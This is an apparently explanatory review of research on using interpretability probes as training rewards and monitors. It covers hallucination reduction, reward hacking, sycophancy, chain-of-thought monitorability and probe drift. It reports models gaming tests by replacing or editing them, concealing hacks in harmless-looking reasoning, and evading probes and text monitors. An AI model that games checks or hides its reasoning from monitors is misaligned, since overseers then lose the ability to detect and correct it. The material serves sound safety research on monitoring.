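SOLiD used a lie detector only to decide who would review a response. A developer can also use a probe's score as the reward, which takes reviewers out of the training loop. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that a model states as fact. The trained model, running with probes that flagged doubtful claims as it wrote, left 58% fewer unresolved false claims than the original model. The original model improved by about 31% in the same setup, so more than half of the reduction did not require training.

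The researchers work at Goodfire, the interpretability company that built the reward-hacking probes described earlier. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Silico, a platform for designing models with interpretability tools, and advertises it on the same page as *Features as Rewards*, its summary for general readers.

### Four probes and three choices

Prasad and colleagues worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers. Each answer goes through four steps:

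1. A localisation probe reads the activations token by token and marks every checkable claim, such as a name, a date or a number.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is false and flags it at 0.7 or above.
3. In a separate context, the model sees its answer with the flagged claim pointed out. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation that does so.
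4. A reward probe grades the continuation. One probe grades corrections and another grades retractions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, produced the labels for all four probes, using web search to check the facts. It extracted about 5 million claims from the original model's answers and found 23% of them unsupported. When Prasad and colleagues pointed these out to the original model, it maintained 39% of them. It tried to correct another 48%, but only 15% of those corrections succeeded. It retracted only 13%, though 69% of those retractions succeeded.

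The method depends on the model representing more about a claim's truth than its text conveys. In a test that supports this, the researchers sampled up to 256 continuations from the untrained model and selected one using either the reward probes or the same model's grades of each continuation from 1 to 10. With 256 samples, the continuations selected by the probes resolved the false claim nearly 15 percentage points more often than those selected by the grades.

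In training, the model wrote 32 continuations for each flagged claim. A frozen copy of the original model first judged whether each one was readable and specific. The rewards were then:

| Continuation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correction | the probe's probability that it fixed the error, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Retraction | the probe's probability that it withdrew the right claim, adjusted and multiplied by 0.65 |
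| Maintaining the claim | 0 |
| Vague, or mentions the grading setup | 0 |
| Unreadable or badly formatted | −0.2 |

The adjustment to retractions pushed the model towards three corrections for every two retractions. Without this or a similar adjustment, the model would probably have learned mostly to retract, which is easier. After 60 training steps, it correctly retracted half of the false claims that the probes caught and fixed under 3%. By step 360, it fixed about 17%.

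### Where the 58% comes from

The table gives the average number of false claims per answer on held-out prompts, over three training runs. Each reduction follows the paper's formula and is a share of the original average of 17.5 false claims.

| Setup | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, nothing inserted | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
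| Trained model, corrections and retractions left in the answer | 9.6 | 35% |
| The same, after counting the claims they resolve or spoil | 7.4 | 13% |

Only the 10% is a change in how the model writes when no probe is running. That change was a side effect, since training rewarded the continuations and not the original answers. The 35% came from leaving each correction or retraction in the text, where the model read it before writing the next sentence. This can stop the model from basing later claims on an earlier mistake, and it may also make the model more careful in general. The model also made slightly fewer claims (59 per answer instead of 64), but that accounts for only a small part of the 35% fall.

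The remaining 13% came from resolving individual claims. The probes caught 56% of the false claims in these answers, and the trained model resolved 58% of those it was shown, fixing 22% and retracting 36%. A retracted claim counts as resolved even though the false statement stays in the answer, followed by its withdrawal. The headline figure therefore overstates how often readers get the correct information.

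A fair estimate of what training added compares the trained model with the original model, using the same probes and inserted corrections for both. By the same formula, the original model's false claims fell from 17.5 to 13.0 per answer through the corrections' effect on later text, and to 12.0 after counting the claims it resolved, a 31% reduction. Goodfire also reports an in-context reduction of 24.9% for the original model. The trained model's 58% reduction included picking the best of 32 continuations, which the original model did not do in this comparison. With one continuation each, the reductions were about 57% for the trained model and 31% for the original, so training added roughly 25 percentage points.

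Training also made the model worse at keeping true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. The original model kept 38% of these claims, while the trained model, with best-of-32, kept none in any of the three runs. This happened because maintaining a claim earned 0 and any acceptable correction earned at least 0.1, so training did not reward the model for disagreeing with the probe, even when the probe was wrong.

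This did little harm here because about 85% of the flags were right. If the model resolves 58% of correctly flagged claims and spoils every wrongly flagged one, flagging directly spoils more claims than it resolves once more than about 37% of flags are wrong. The share of wrong flags rises as the model makes fewer false claims. The probes flagged 61% of the trained model's false claims and about 2.6% of its other claims when nothing was inserted. At those rates, about 45% of flags would be wrong for a model that got only 5% of its claims wrong. More than a quarter of Gemma's claims were false, so a developer with a more accurate model could not expect the same benefit without changing the reward or the threshold.

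Gemini graded these results with the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes could have learned the same mistake, and the evaluation would have counted it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to limit this risk. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little, and the largest drop was on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers with nothing inserted, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

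### What the probes saved

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to grade the continuations would have cost $344,064 over the first 300 training steps. The probe-based rewards cost about $3,818 in computing, roughly 90 times less. Goodfire's summary gives a different figure for the probe-based rewards, about $2,500 for some 360 steps.

Neither figure appears to include the cost of the labels. At 32,768 continuations per step, the Gemini estimate works out to 3.5 cents per continuation. Gemini had already graded about 659,000 continuations to train the two reward probes. At that price, the grading would have cost about $23,000, several times the cost of running the probes. Checking 5 million claims twice, in batches, would have added more. The saving is still substantial, and it grows if a developer reuses the probes for further training.

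The labels would be harder to get for stated reasoning. A web search can show whether a date is right, but checking whether a hint caused an answer requires running the model again without the hint, as in Mirtaheri and Belkin's tests.

### Why the reward acts on text

Many researchers worry that a model trained on a probe's score will learn to change its activations instead of its behaviour. The mathematics of the training method shows when training can directly push the model to do this.

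Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes the text y, and R(y) the reward for that text. Reinforcement learning tries to increase the average reward:

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

The sum runs over all possible texts. Write ∇ for the rate of change with respect to the policy's weights. If R(y) is fixed for each text, only π changes:

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

Since ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), this equals

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y) = E[R(y) ∇ log π(y)]

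In the policy gradient method, the developer samples some texts, scores them, and raises or lowers the probability of each according to its score. The reward is only a number that multiplies the gradient of the text's log-probability.

Suppose the policy chooses between two continuations, A and B, with equal probability, and the probe scores them 0.9 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.5. If one adjustable number sets the preference for each continuation, the gradient is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, so training makes A more likely. The update would be the same if a person had given the two scores, because it doesn't depend on how the scores were produced.

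Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read each continuation after the policy had written it. The reward therefore depended on the text and not on the policy's own activations, so the policy could raise its reward only by writing something different.

A probe inside a differentiable loss works differently. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, added a toxicity probe to ordinary training on text:

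loss = L + λ p(h)

L is the usual loss for predicting the next token, h is the model's own activation vector, p(h) is the probe's probability that the text is toxic, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a linear probe with weights w, the penalty's gradient with respect to h is

λ p(1 − p) w

Each training step therefore tends to move h directly against w, the direction the probe reads. The text here is a fixed training example, so the penalty can fall only if the model represents the same words differently. This may change what the model later writes, but the loss doesn't require it to.

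The results were weak. Ordinary training on toxic comments raised the share of toxic responses from 22% to 38%, while training with the penalty raised it to 35%. The difference was three responses on 100 test prompts, in a single run of a 1-billion-parameter model. In a separate comparison with ten probes, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 did not reliably help. After training with the penalty, the probe used in it had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training. A newly trained probe still reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz take this as a sign that toxicity was still easy to detect, but along slightly different directions.

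Wehner and Fritz also used a probe indirectly. The original model wrote five responses to each prompt, and they used DPO to train it to prefer the response with the lowest probe score for toxicity over the one with the highest. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when they chose the pairs with a text classifier. New probes trained afterwards detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.770 after training with the text classifier. They suggest that training on pairs chosen with a probe encourages a model to preserve the features that the probe reads. They did only one run per condition, and the results were noisy, so this hypothesis needs more testing before it is a good reason to prefer probes.

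### Pressure without a gradient

When the gradient does not pass through the probe, training puts only indirect pressure on the activations the probe reads. The reward still affects those activations by determining which texts training reinforces.

When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, its score is a fixed function of the text, but it still makes mistakes, as any reward model does, and training can exploit them. Suppose the policy writes a false correction that the frozen model represents much as it represents true ones. The probe gives it 0.9, and the policy gradient makes it more likely, just as it would a true correction with the same score. Over many steps, training can find such texts and make them more common, as best-of-n sampling did in the earlier example. Best-of-n sampling can make a text at most n times as likely, but training has no such limit.

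These updates can also shift the model's activations as a side effect, so a probe may be less accurate on the trained model even though no gradient directly targeted the probe's direction.

An arrangement between these two uses the score as a plain reward but computes it from the policy's own activations. The reward for a text then depends on the policy's weights, and the exact gradient gains a term:

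∇J = E[R(y) ∇ log π(y)] + E[∇R(y)]

Standard reinforcement learning leaves out the second term, so again no gradient passes through the probe. But if an update happens to lower the probe's score on a bad response, that response gets a higher reward, and training reinforces it. Small shifts in the activations can accumulate this way.

| How training uses the probe | Gradient through the probe | Can changed activations alter the score of the same text? |
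|---|---|---|
| Reward from a frozen copy | no | no |
| Reward from the policy's own activations | no | yes |
| Term in a differentiable loss | yes | yes |

### Did Goodfire's probes still work afterwards?

Prasad and colleagues argue that in their case the intended behaviour was easier for the policy to learn than a way to exploit the probe. The best evidence is Gemini's grading. With nothing inserted and one continuation per claim, the share of caught false claims that the model resolved rose from 17% before training to 52% after. Selecting the best of 256 continuations from the original model reached only 34%. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the reward probes, its results under Gemini's grading should not have improved so much.

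The two probes that find false claims also still worked fairly well on the trained model's activations. They caught 61% of its false claims, compared with 62% of the original model's. When corrections were inserted, they caught 56% of the trained model's false claims, perhaps because the remaining mistakes were harder to detect. These two probes never supplied the reward, but they determined which claims the model was trained on.

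The researchers compared two ways of using the reward probes to pick the best of 32 continuations from the trained policy. One ran the probes on the frozen copy's activations, and the other ran them on the policy's own. Both resolved about 55% of the caught claims. In its summary, Goodfire calls this an encouraging sign that a probe can still be useful for monitoring after training.

The comparison is less informative than it looks, because selection made little difference after training. A single continuation from the trained policy resolved 52%, and in one of the three runs, picking the best of 32 did slightly worse than taking one. In the original model, the same selection had raised the figure from 17% to 31%. When good selection adds only about 3 points, a probe that had become less accurate could produce nearly the same result as one that hadn't. The trained policy's continuations may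 also have become too similar for selection to help. Measuring the probes' accuracy on the new continuations would distinguish these explanations.

Training was also fairly short, at 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say that more optimisation could change the outcome. Their KL penalty was small (a weight of 0.02), and they replaced the reference model with the current policy every 192 steps, so the penalty did not keep the policy close to the original model for the whole run.

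### Penalties against reward hacking

Training in *Features as Rewards* never rewarded the model for being wrong. A harder case is a task that itself rewards bad behaviour, which the probe then has to counteract. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built three such tasks for Qwen3-4B in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, and ran each experiment ten times with the training data in different orders. The model wrote no chain of thought. The probes used the activations of the policy being trained. A developer would probably want the same in a large training run, since running a frozen copy takes extra compute.

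In the coding task, the model earned 3 points for passing a set of tests and 0.5 for code that ran, but it could also pass by replacing the tests with its own. Without a monitor, every run ended in reward hacking. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on other datasets and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the probe flagged a response. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the resulting models solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

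Low accuracy alone does not explain the failure. The researchers simulated monitors that gave the wrong verdict at random 10% or 30% of the time, and these did as well as or better than real monitors of similar accuracy. A policy can learn a real probe's mistakes because the probe repeats them, while random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

The rewards show why a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy can work. Suppose the penalty is 3 points and an honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time:

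- Hacking: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- Honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty earns more on average. Honesty and hacking earn the same when the probe's accuracy is about 83%. But if a policy uses a kind of hack that the probe catches only half the time, hacking earns 2 points on average, whatever the probe's average accuracy was before training. SOLiD had the same problem with lies that its detector missed.

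Wong and colleagues also measured how training changed the activations. For the same response, they compared the probe's score on the trained policy's activations with its score on the original model's. In the penalty runs, the policy first learned hacks whose text the probe misjudged. Once hacking was common, the scores from the policy's own activations fell further, by 0.24 on average. An ordinary reward penalty therefore shifted the activations even though no gradient passed through the probe.

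Such a shift could occur even when the hacking rate was low. The researchers trained another probe on hacks from three earlier runs of the same task. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model never started hacking and the scores did not drift. In seven runs with the data in a new order, the probe also suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted by 0.32. Earlier tests by the same group, with only three runs per setting, had also found that a penalty from a probe trained on this kind of hack prevented it. The later measurements suggest that good behaviour in such runs is weak evidence that the probe remains accurate.

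Weak or infrequent penalties didn't stop hacking. Stronger penalties stopped it more often, but were also associated with more drift. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers.

Dropping flagged responses from training, instead of penalising them, avoided the drift entirely. A dropped response gives no reward signal, so training doesn't push the policy away from whatever the probe detects. Some runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed.

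The researchers then combined dropping with a lower threshold and easier problems. In a medical task where the model could earn points by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, this reduced the behaviour to the level of a model trained without that loophole, with a 1.2% loss in performance. In a biography-writing task where the model earned points for adding facts, even false ones, the probe reduced reward hacking by only 9%, while a capable language model that read the text reduced it by 86%.

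The biography experiment and Goodfire's both used probes to reduce false claims, but their results differed. Goodfire trained its probes on millions of labelled claims from the same model on the same kind of prompt. The biography probe was trained on other data, and it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged, down from 68% on its training set. It also had to counteract a reward that favoured invented detail, and training could change the activations it read. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but no experiment has yet separated their effects.

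*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) computes the usual reward, then lowers the GRPO advantage of responses whose activations indicate a shortcut. Scaling the advantage down worked better than subtracting a fixed amount, because it had the most effect on the high-reward hacks that drive training and left low-reward responses nearly unchanged. The method did not noticeably harm coding ability in an environment without the loophole.

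### Sycophancy and the choice of optimiser

The idea of subtracting a probe's score from a reward is older than these trials. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used it against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. Their probe read a reward model's activations, and they changed the reward to

new reward = R − λS

where R is the reward model's ordinary score and S is the probe's sycophancy score. They chose λ so that typical variation in the penalty was three quarters as large as typical variation in R, which left the ordinary reward with more weight.

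To test the new reward, the researchers had a language model write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and kept the highest-scoring comment for each poem. They measured how much more favourable the comments were when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. As they sampled more comments, this difference grew with the ordinary reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but shrank with the new reward.

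Wehner and Fritz cite this result as evidence about penalising probe scores during training, but Papadatos and Freedman never trained the language model. They only selected among its outputs, so the n-fold limit applied, and they kept the reward model and its probe fixed. The result shows that the penalty ranked ordinary responses usefully, which is a less demanding test than repeatedly updating the language model against the penalty.

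*Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a student project by Carneiro at Stanford, added a similar signal to a training reward. The signal measured how far the activations lay along a sycophancy direction. It fell more than one standard deviation below its original level, but a language model that judged the responses found no significant change in sycophancy. Carneiro limits the conclusion to one model, one task and one choice of reward weights.

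### When a better internal score does not help

A probe can measure a real property and still make a poor reward if increasing its score doesn't improve the outcome. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports such a case in Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. A sparse autoencoder found features that tracked the task and its phases, and some were associated with success in a small pilot. The experiment then used the feature score to choose the highest-scoring of several candidate movement sequences, without training the model.

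The chosen movements scored much higher than random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as when movements were chosen at random. The unmodified model succeeded in all four, and a version that sampled its movements without reranking succeeded in three. Four episodes are too few to show that the features did harm, but the score rose sharply with no sign of a benefit, and training on it would have reinforced the same choices.

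In other tasks, a probe may work well but add nothing to a check that is already available. In a small test, the experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic problems whose prompts included a particular wrong answer, which a faulty grader accepted as well as the right one. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the wrong answer. A linear probe detected the copied answers with an AUROC of 0.998, but a program that compared the model's answer with the prompt caught every one. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565.

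The experimenter then changed the grader to require written steps, hoping to produce a less obvious hack. The model never learned one, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. This was a single run of a very small model, and larger models find less obvious hacks. But when a program can recompute the right answer, fixing the grader takes less work than building a probe, and it gives the policy no internal signal to evade.

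## How training can weaken the evidence from probes and written reasoning

A developer who corrects a model through training still has to monitor the result, but after training the written reasoning may stop mentioning what drives the answer, and the probe may stop detecting it. In several experiments only one of the two failed, so a developer who checks both has a better chance of noticing when the stated reasoning is still wrong.

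### Training that penalises what the reasoning reveals

If a grader can see the chain of thought (CoT), a model that reasons openly about cheating may receive less reward than one that cheats without mentioning it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a measurement of this effect from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the reasoning. Over the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

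If the 26% rise is a fair measure of hacking, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that caught every mention would therefore have recorded 10% fewer hacks, even though hacking had increased. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, although the comparison covers only two runs.

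Written reasoning can also become weaker evidence after training first appears to succeed. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) followed models trained on programming, mathematics and formal proofs, with one reward for the task and another for satisfying a CoT monitor. On the programming problems, hacking declined for about 400 steps, then returned in a form that the monitor missed. A developer who stopped checking at step 400 would not have seen it return.

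The researchers also estimated how much the reasoning tells a reader about the output, using mutual information:

I(O; Z | X) = average of ln [p(O | Z, X) / p(O | X)]

Here X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. Suppose that half of a model's responses to some prompt are hacks. If the reasoning always reveals which responses are hacks, the reader's probability for what happened goes from 0.5 to 1, and the information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the reasoning reads the same either way, the information is zero. In all three environments, the information fell further with the monitor reward than with the task reward alone, and the monitor's accuracy fell too. The monitor reward did slow the growth of hacking, but the developer could detect less of the hacking that remained.

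Probes can still detect hacking after a text monitor has failed in this way. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) describes open models that were rewarded both for the task and for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. In one environment, the models could solve basic programming problems honestly. In the other, called Largest Island, hacking was the only way to earn the task reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to hack. Linear probes on the residual stream at the reasoning tokens still flagged most of the hacking responses (high recall, or true positive rate, TPR). This is evidence that information about the hacking survived in the activations, but it doesn't show that the probes were ready for use, because recall doesn't measure how many honest responses they would also flag.

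In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme failure of a text monitor. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems where it could cheat, for example by editing the tests. The system prompts invited shortcuts, because under a neutral prompt the model took them in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. When the training penalty came from a monitor that read only visible text, that monitor's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. An activation monitor that was not used in training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

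An AUROC of 0.14 is worse than the 0.5 that a monitor with no signal would get. The monitor now scored a randomly chosen honest solution as more suspicious than a randomly chosen dishonest one 86% of the time. An operator who sent its highest-scoring solutions to reviewers would have sent mostly honest ones.

In both experiments, the probe or activation monitor stayed accurate when training penalised something else. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) recounts that in some experiments, models optimised against activation monitors learned to evade them. However, when Jiang and colleagues also used their own activation monitor as the penalty, it stayed accurate while the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. When Wong and colleagues used probes as penalties, a probe trained on other datasets usually failed to stop the hacking,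 while one trained on hacks from the same task suppressed it. Jiang and colleagues' monitor was more like the second probe, since they could train it on 133,009 labelled attempts by the same model in the same environments.

### Losing the signal without a monitor in training

Written reasoning can become less informative even if nobody rewards or penalises it. In the mutual-information experiments, the reasoning became obfuscated when the model was trained on the task reward alone. By contrast, mentions of hacking held steady in Google's comparison run, but Google counted words rather than estimating information, and used different tasks.

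Training on task reward can also help. Reasoning reportedly becomes more faithful and informative early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) examined this improvement and found that it depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity. A developer therefore has to measure whether the reasoning got better or worse, and can't assume either from the training method.

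OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of that time did not appear to meaningfully damage monitorability. But in November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought (CoT) as they become more capable. It based this on two indirect measures: how much a model can do without a CoT, and how well it can control what its CoT looks like.

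Korbak and colleagues argue that a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. How long the chain must be depends on how much the model can do while computing one token, which is why its ability without a CoT matters. Suppose a problem takes 12 dependent steps. A model that can do three steps per token has to write down three intermediate results before it answers. A model that can do six has to write down one, and a model that can do all 12 can answer immediately. Real models have no such sharp limit, but the more a model can do silently, the fewer of its steps a monitor is sure to see.

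Pachocki and colleagues found that this ability improves as the perplexity of the base model falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(token))

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining mainly aims to lower perplexity, so here the loss of monitorability is a by-product of ordinary progress. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a CoT. This evidence is only partly independent because it draws on OpenAI's results, and newer models with lower perplexity also tend to differ in other ways.

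Some architectural changes have the same effect. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model with a method called recurrent depth, or looped transformers, and that safety experts feared it would speed up the loss of readable reasoning. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token. If a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them four times, each token gets 120 layers of computation. A result from a late layer can then return to an earlier one without passing through the text, which removes a premise of Korbak and colleagues' argument. A probe can still read the activations, but the looped layers produce several vectors per token, and a probe trained on one pass may not work on another.

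The other measure, controllability, is how well a model can shape its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding a particular word. A model that can't do this when asked would presumably struggle to hide its reasoning from a monitor. In March 2026 OpenAI found that controllability was low in frontier models, rose with model size, and fell quickly with more post-training and longer thinking. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Both findings may be right for the models and training they covered, but the March finding is no longer a reason to expect more reinforcement learning to keep reasoning readable. Cheng adds that Google's Gemini models generally score higher on controllability than OpenAI's, so results from one developer's models may not apply to another's.

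Neither measure shows what a model does in practice. A model may be able to solve a problem silently but still write out the steps, or be able to control its reasoning but never use that ability to conceal anything. Pachocki and colleagues call their proxies imperfect for this reason. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides more direct evidence. It reports that AISI's tests of models before release indicate that several properties that make them monitorable are weakening.

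A developer can avoid direct pressure on a monitor by keeping it out of training, but this doesn't prevent changes like these, which would occur even without the monitor.

### Old probes on a changed model

Training unrelated to a probe can also make it outdated. The evidence on this is more reassuring, at least for probes that detect harmful requests. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models. He applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of that model and to a reasoning model made by training the same base on 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1.

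Tsatsos used a difference of means to find the direction that separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. In the successor models, this direction had rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet the old probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on XSTest, the prompt set used to train them, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set.

A little geometry shows why a large rotation can do so little harm. If the direction between the two classes turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a probe that reads the old direction keeps a share cos θ of the distance between the class averages. At 30° that is 87%. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve, with averages three standard deviations apart before training:

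| Rotation | AUROC of the old probe | TPR at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 75% |
| 30° | 0.97 | 61% |
| 60° | 0.86 | 20% |
| 80° | 0.64 | 4% |

A 30° rotation barely changes the AUROC, but at a strict threshold the probe misses 39% of bad cases instead of 25%. Operators who need few false alarms should therefore compare true positive rates at the threshold they use. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, somewhat more than the 82% to 86% expected from rotation alone. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in accuracy, so measuring the angle cannot replace testing the probe.

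Training can also cause a problem that AUROC doesn't measure, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the responses. The lie detector in the first section's example had an AUROC of 0.83 and a highest score of 0.9. If training halves every score, the AUROC stays the same, but the highest score falls to 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing. The operator can fix this by resetting the threshold, provided someone has labelled responses from the new model.

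A probe can also keep making the same mistakes after the model changes. XSTest pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with questions about killing a person, so alarming words appear in both harmless and harmful questions. On XSTest, the probes beat a classifier that used only the prompt's text by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On the separate set, the margin was as small as 0.03 for some models, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. The probes had kept some of their sensitivity to alarming language when the model changed.

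Tsatsos did not test models trained with reinforcement learning, because the available ones had barely changed from their base models. None of this training optimized the models against the probes, either. When Wong and colleagues used a probe's flags as a penalty, the probe's scores on the same responses did drift.

### Comparing behaviour, the old probe and a fresh probe

A fall in the number of flags after training has several possible explanations, as the first section showed with the Qwen model that followed a hidden tag. Three measurements, taken before and after training on the same prompts, can separate most of them:

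1. Measure the behaviour with a test that uses neither the probe nor the stated reasoning. For hints, run each question again without the hint. For code, use tests the model can't see or edit.
2. Run the old probe, with its original weights and threshold, on the new model's activations.
3. Train a fresh probe of the same kind on the new model's activations, using labels from the behavioural test, and evaluate it on prompts left out of its training.

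Before training, the developer can fit several probes to different samples of the data to see how much their accuracy varies by chance. Later differences in accuracy that are smaller than this variation may also be due to chance.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions that contain a hint, and in 300 cases it follows the hint without saying so. The probe catches 270 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other 700 responses, for 277 flags in all. After training, the probe flags only 40 responses. The table gives three invented outcomes consistent with those 40 flags, with the fresh probe set to the same 1% false positive rate.

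| | Before training | Real improvement | Outdated probe | No longer decodable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed uses of the hint | 300 | 33 | 300 | 300 |
| Caught by the old probe | 270 | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| False flags from the old probe | 7 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Total flags from the old probe | 277 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Caught by a fresh probe | 270 | 30 | 267 | 36 |

The behavioural test shows whether the improvement is real. If behaviour has not improved, the newly trained probe shows whether the information is still easy to read from the model's activations.

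*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives examples of two of these outcomes. Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen trained models on the scores of probes for harmfulness or dishonesty, with the gradient passing through the probe. They kept the probes fixed in some runs and updated them after every change to the model in others.

With fixed probes for harmfulness, the training loss reached zero, so the probes classified the models' responses as harmless. But the responses still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, in every model and with every kind of probe. Probes trained from scratch could still detect the harmfulness, which is the outdated-probe pattern. An operator who relied on the original probe would have concluded that the training had worked perfectly. Wehner and Fritz had found a milder version with toxicity, where a new probe regained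 the accuracy that the old one had lost.

An operator who finds this pattern can replace the probe, but should also review any decision based on the old scores, such as which version of the model to release. If the developer then uses the new probe as a training signal, they need another monitor to judge the result.

Updating the probes during training gave better results. For honesty, the researchers tested Qwen3-14B on 100 prompts from MASK, the benchmark that pressures models to lie. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe, with no loss on general benchmarks. After training, a new linear probe had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. These results fit the pattern for real improvement.

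The gain is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the researchers picked the best version of each model using the same 100 prompts. They also measured the fresh probes' AUROC on fixed examples of instructed lies, so it does not show how well the probes would catch the lies the trained model still tells. Hollinsworth and colleagues' detectors were nearly perfect on instructed lies but missed over 90% of uninstructed ones.

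For harmfulness, the behavioural score improved too, and fresh probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the original models' 0.88 and 0.89. But at most 1% of the responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other responses were disrupted text, especially from Mistral 7B. A lower harm score does not mean the model learned the behaviour the developer wanted, so someone has to read a sample of the responses.

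In the remaining pattern, the behaviour continues and a new probe cannot detect it. No experiment described so far clearly shows this. The closest result is from Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose new probe was no better than the old one at catching the few lies left after SOLiD training. Those lies may just have been subtle.

If a fresh probe does fail, the most likely reasons are that it had too few labelled examples, used the wrong layer or token position, or was the wrong kind of probe. For example, Boppana and colleagues' linear probes performed near chance on activations from which an attention probe could read the answer. In the hint example, the activations must still contain some trace of the hint, because the answer depends on it. But they may lack a simple pattern that separates responses the hint decided from those it didn't. The model may also no longer represent its behaviour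 as wrong, as Haralambiev argued for the model trained to justify its hostility, in which case a lie detector has no conflict to find. Until someone finds a probe that works, the operator should treat a low reading as no evidence and rely on behavioural tests.

Successful training leaves few bad cases on which to test a probe. If a probe catches 30 of 33, as in the table, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 98%. Thirty-three cases are also too few to train a good probe. Developers can add fixed examples of the bad behaviour, written by other models or by the original model, and record the new model's activations as it reads them. This tests whether the new model still represents the behaviour in text it reads, but the model may represent its own bad behaviour differently.

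Training can also change a monitor's overall catch rate by changing the mix of cases. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks on one group of prompts and 40% on another, and the model's 300 hacks are split evenly between them. The monitor catches 65% overall. If training leaves 270 hacks in the first group and 30 in the second, it catches 85%, even though its rate on each group is the same. A shift toward the second group would lower the overall rate and could make a sound monitor appear to fail.

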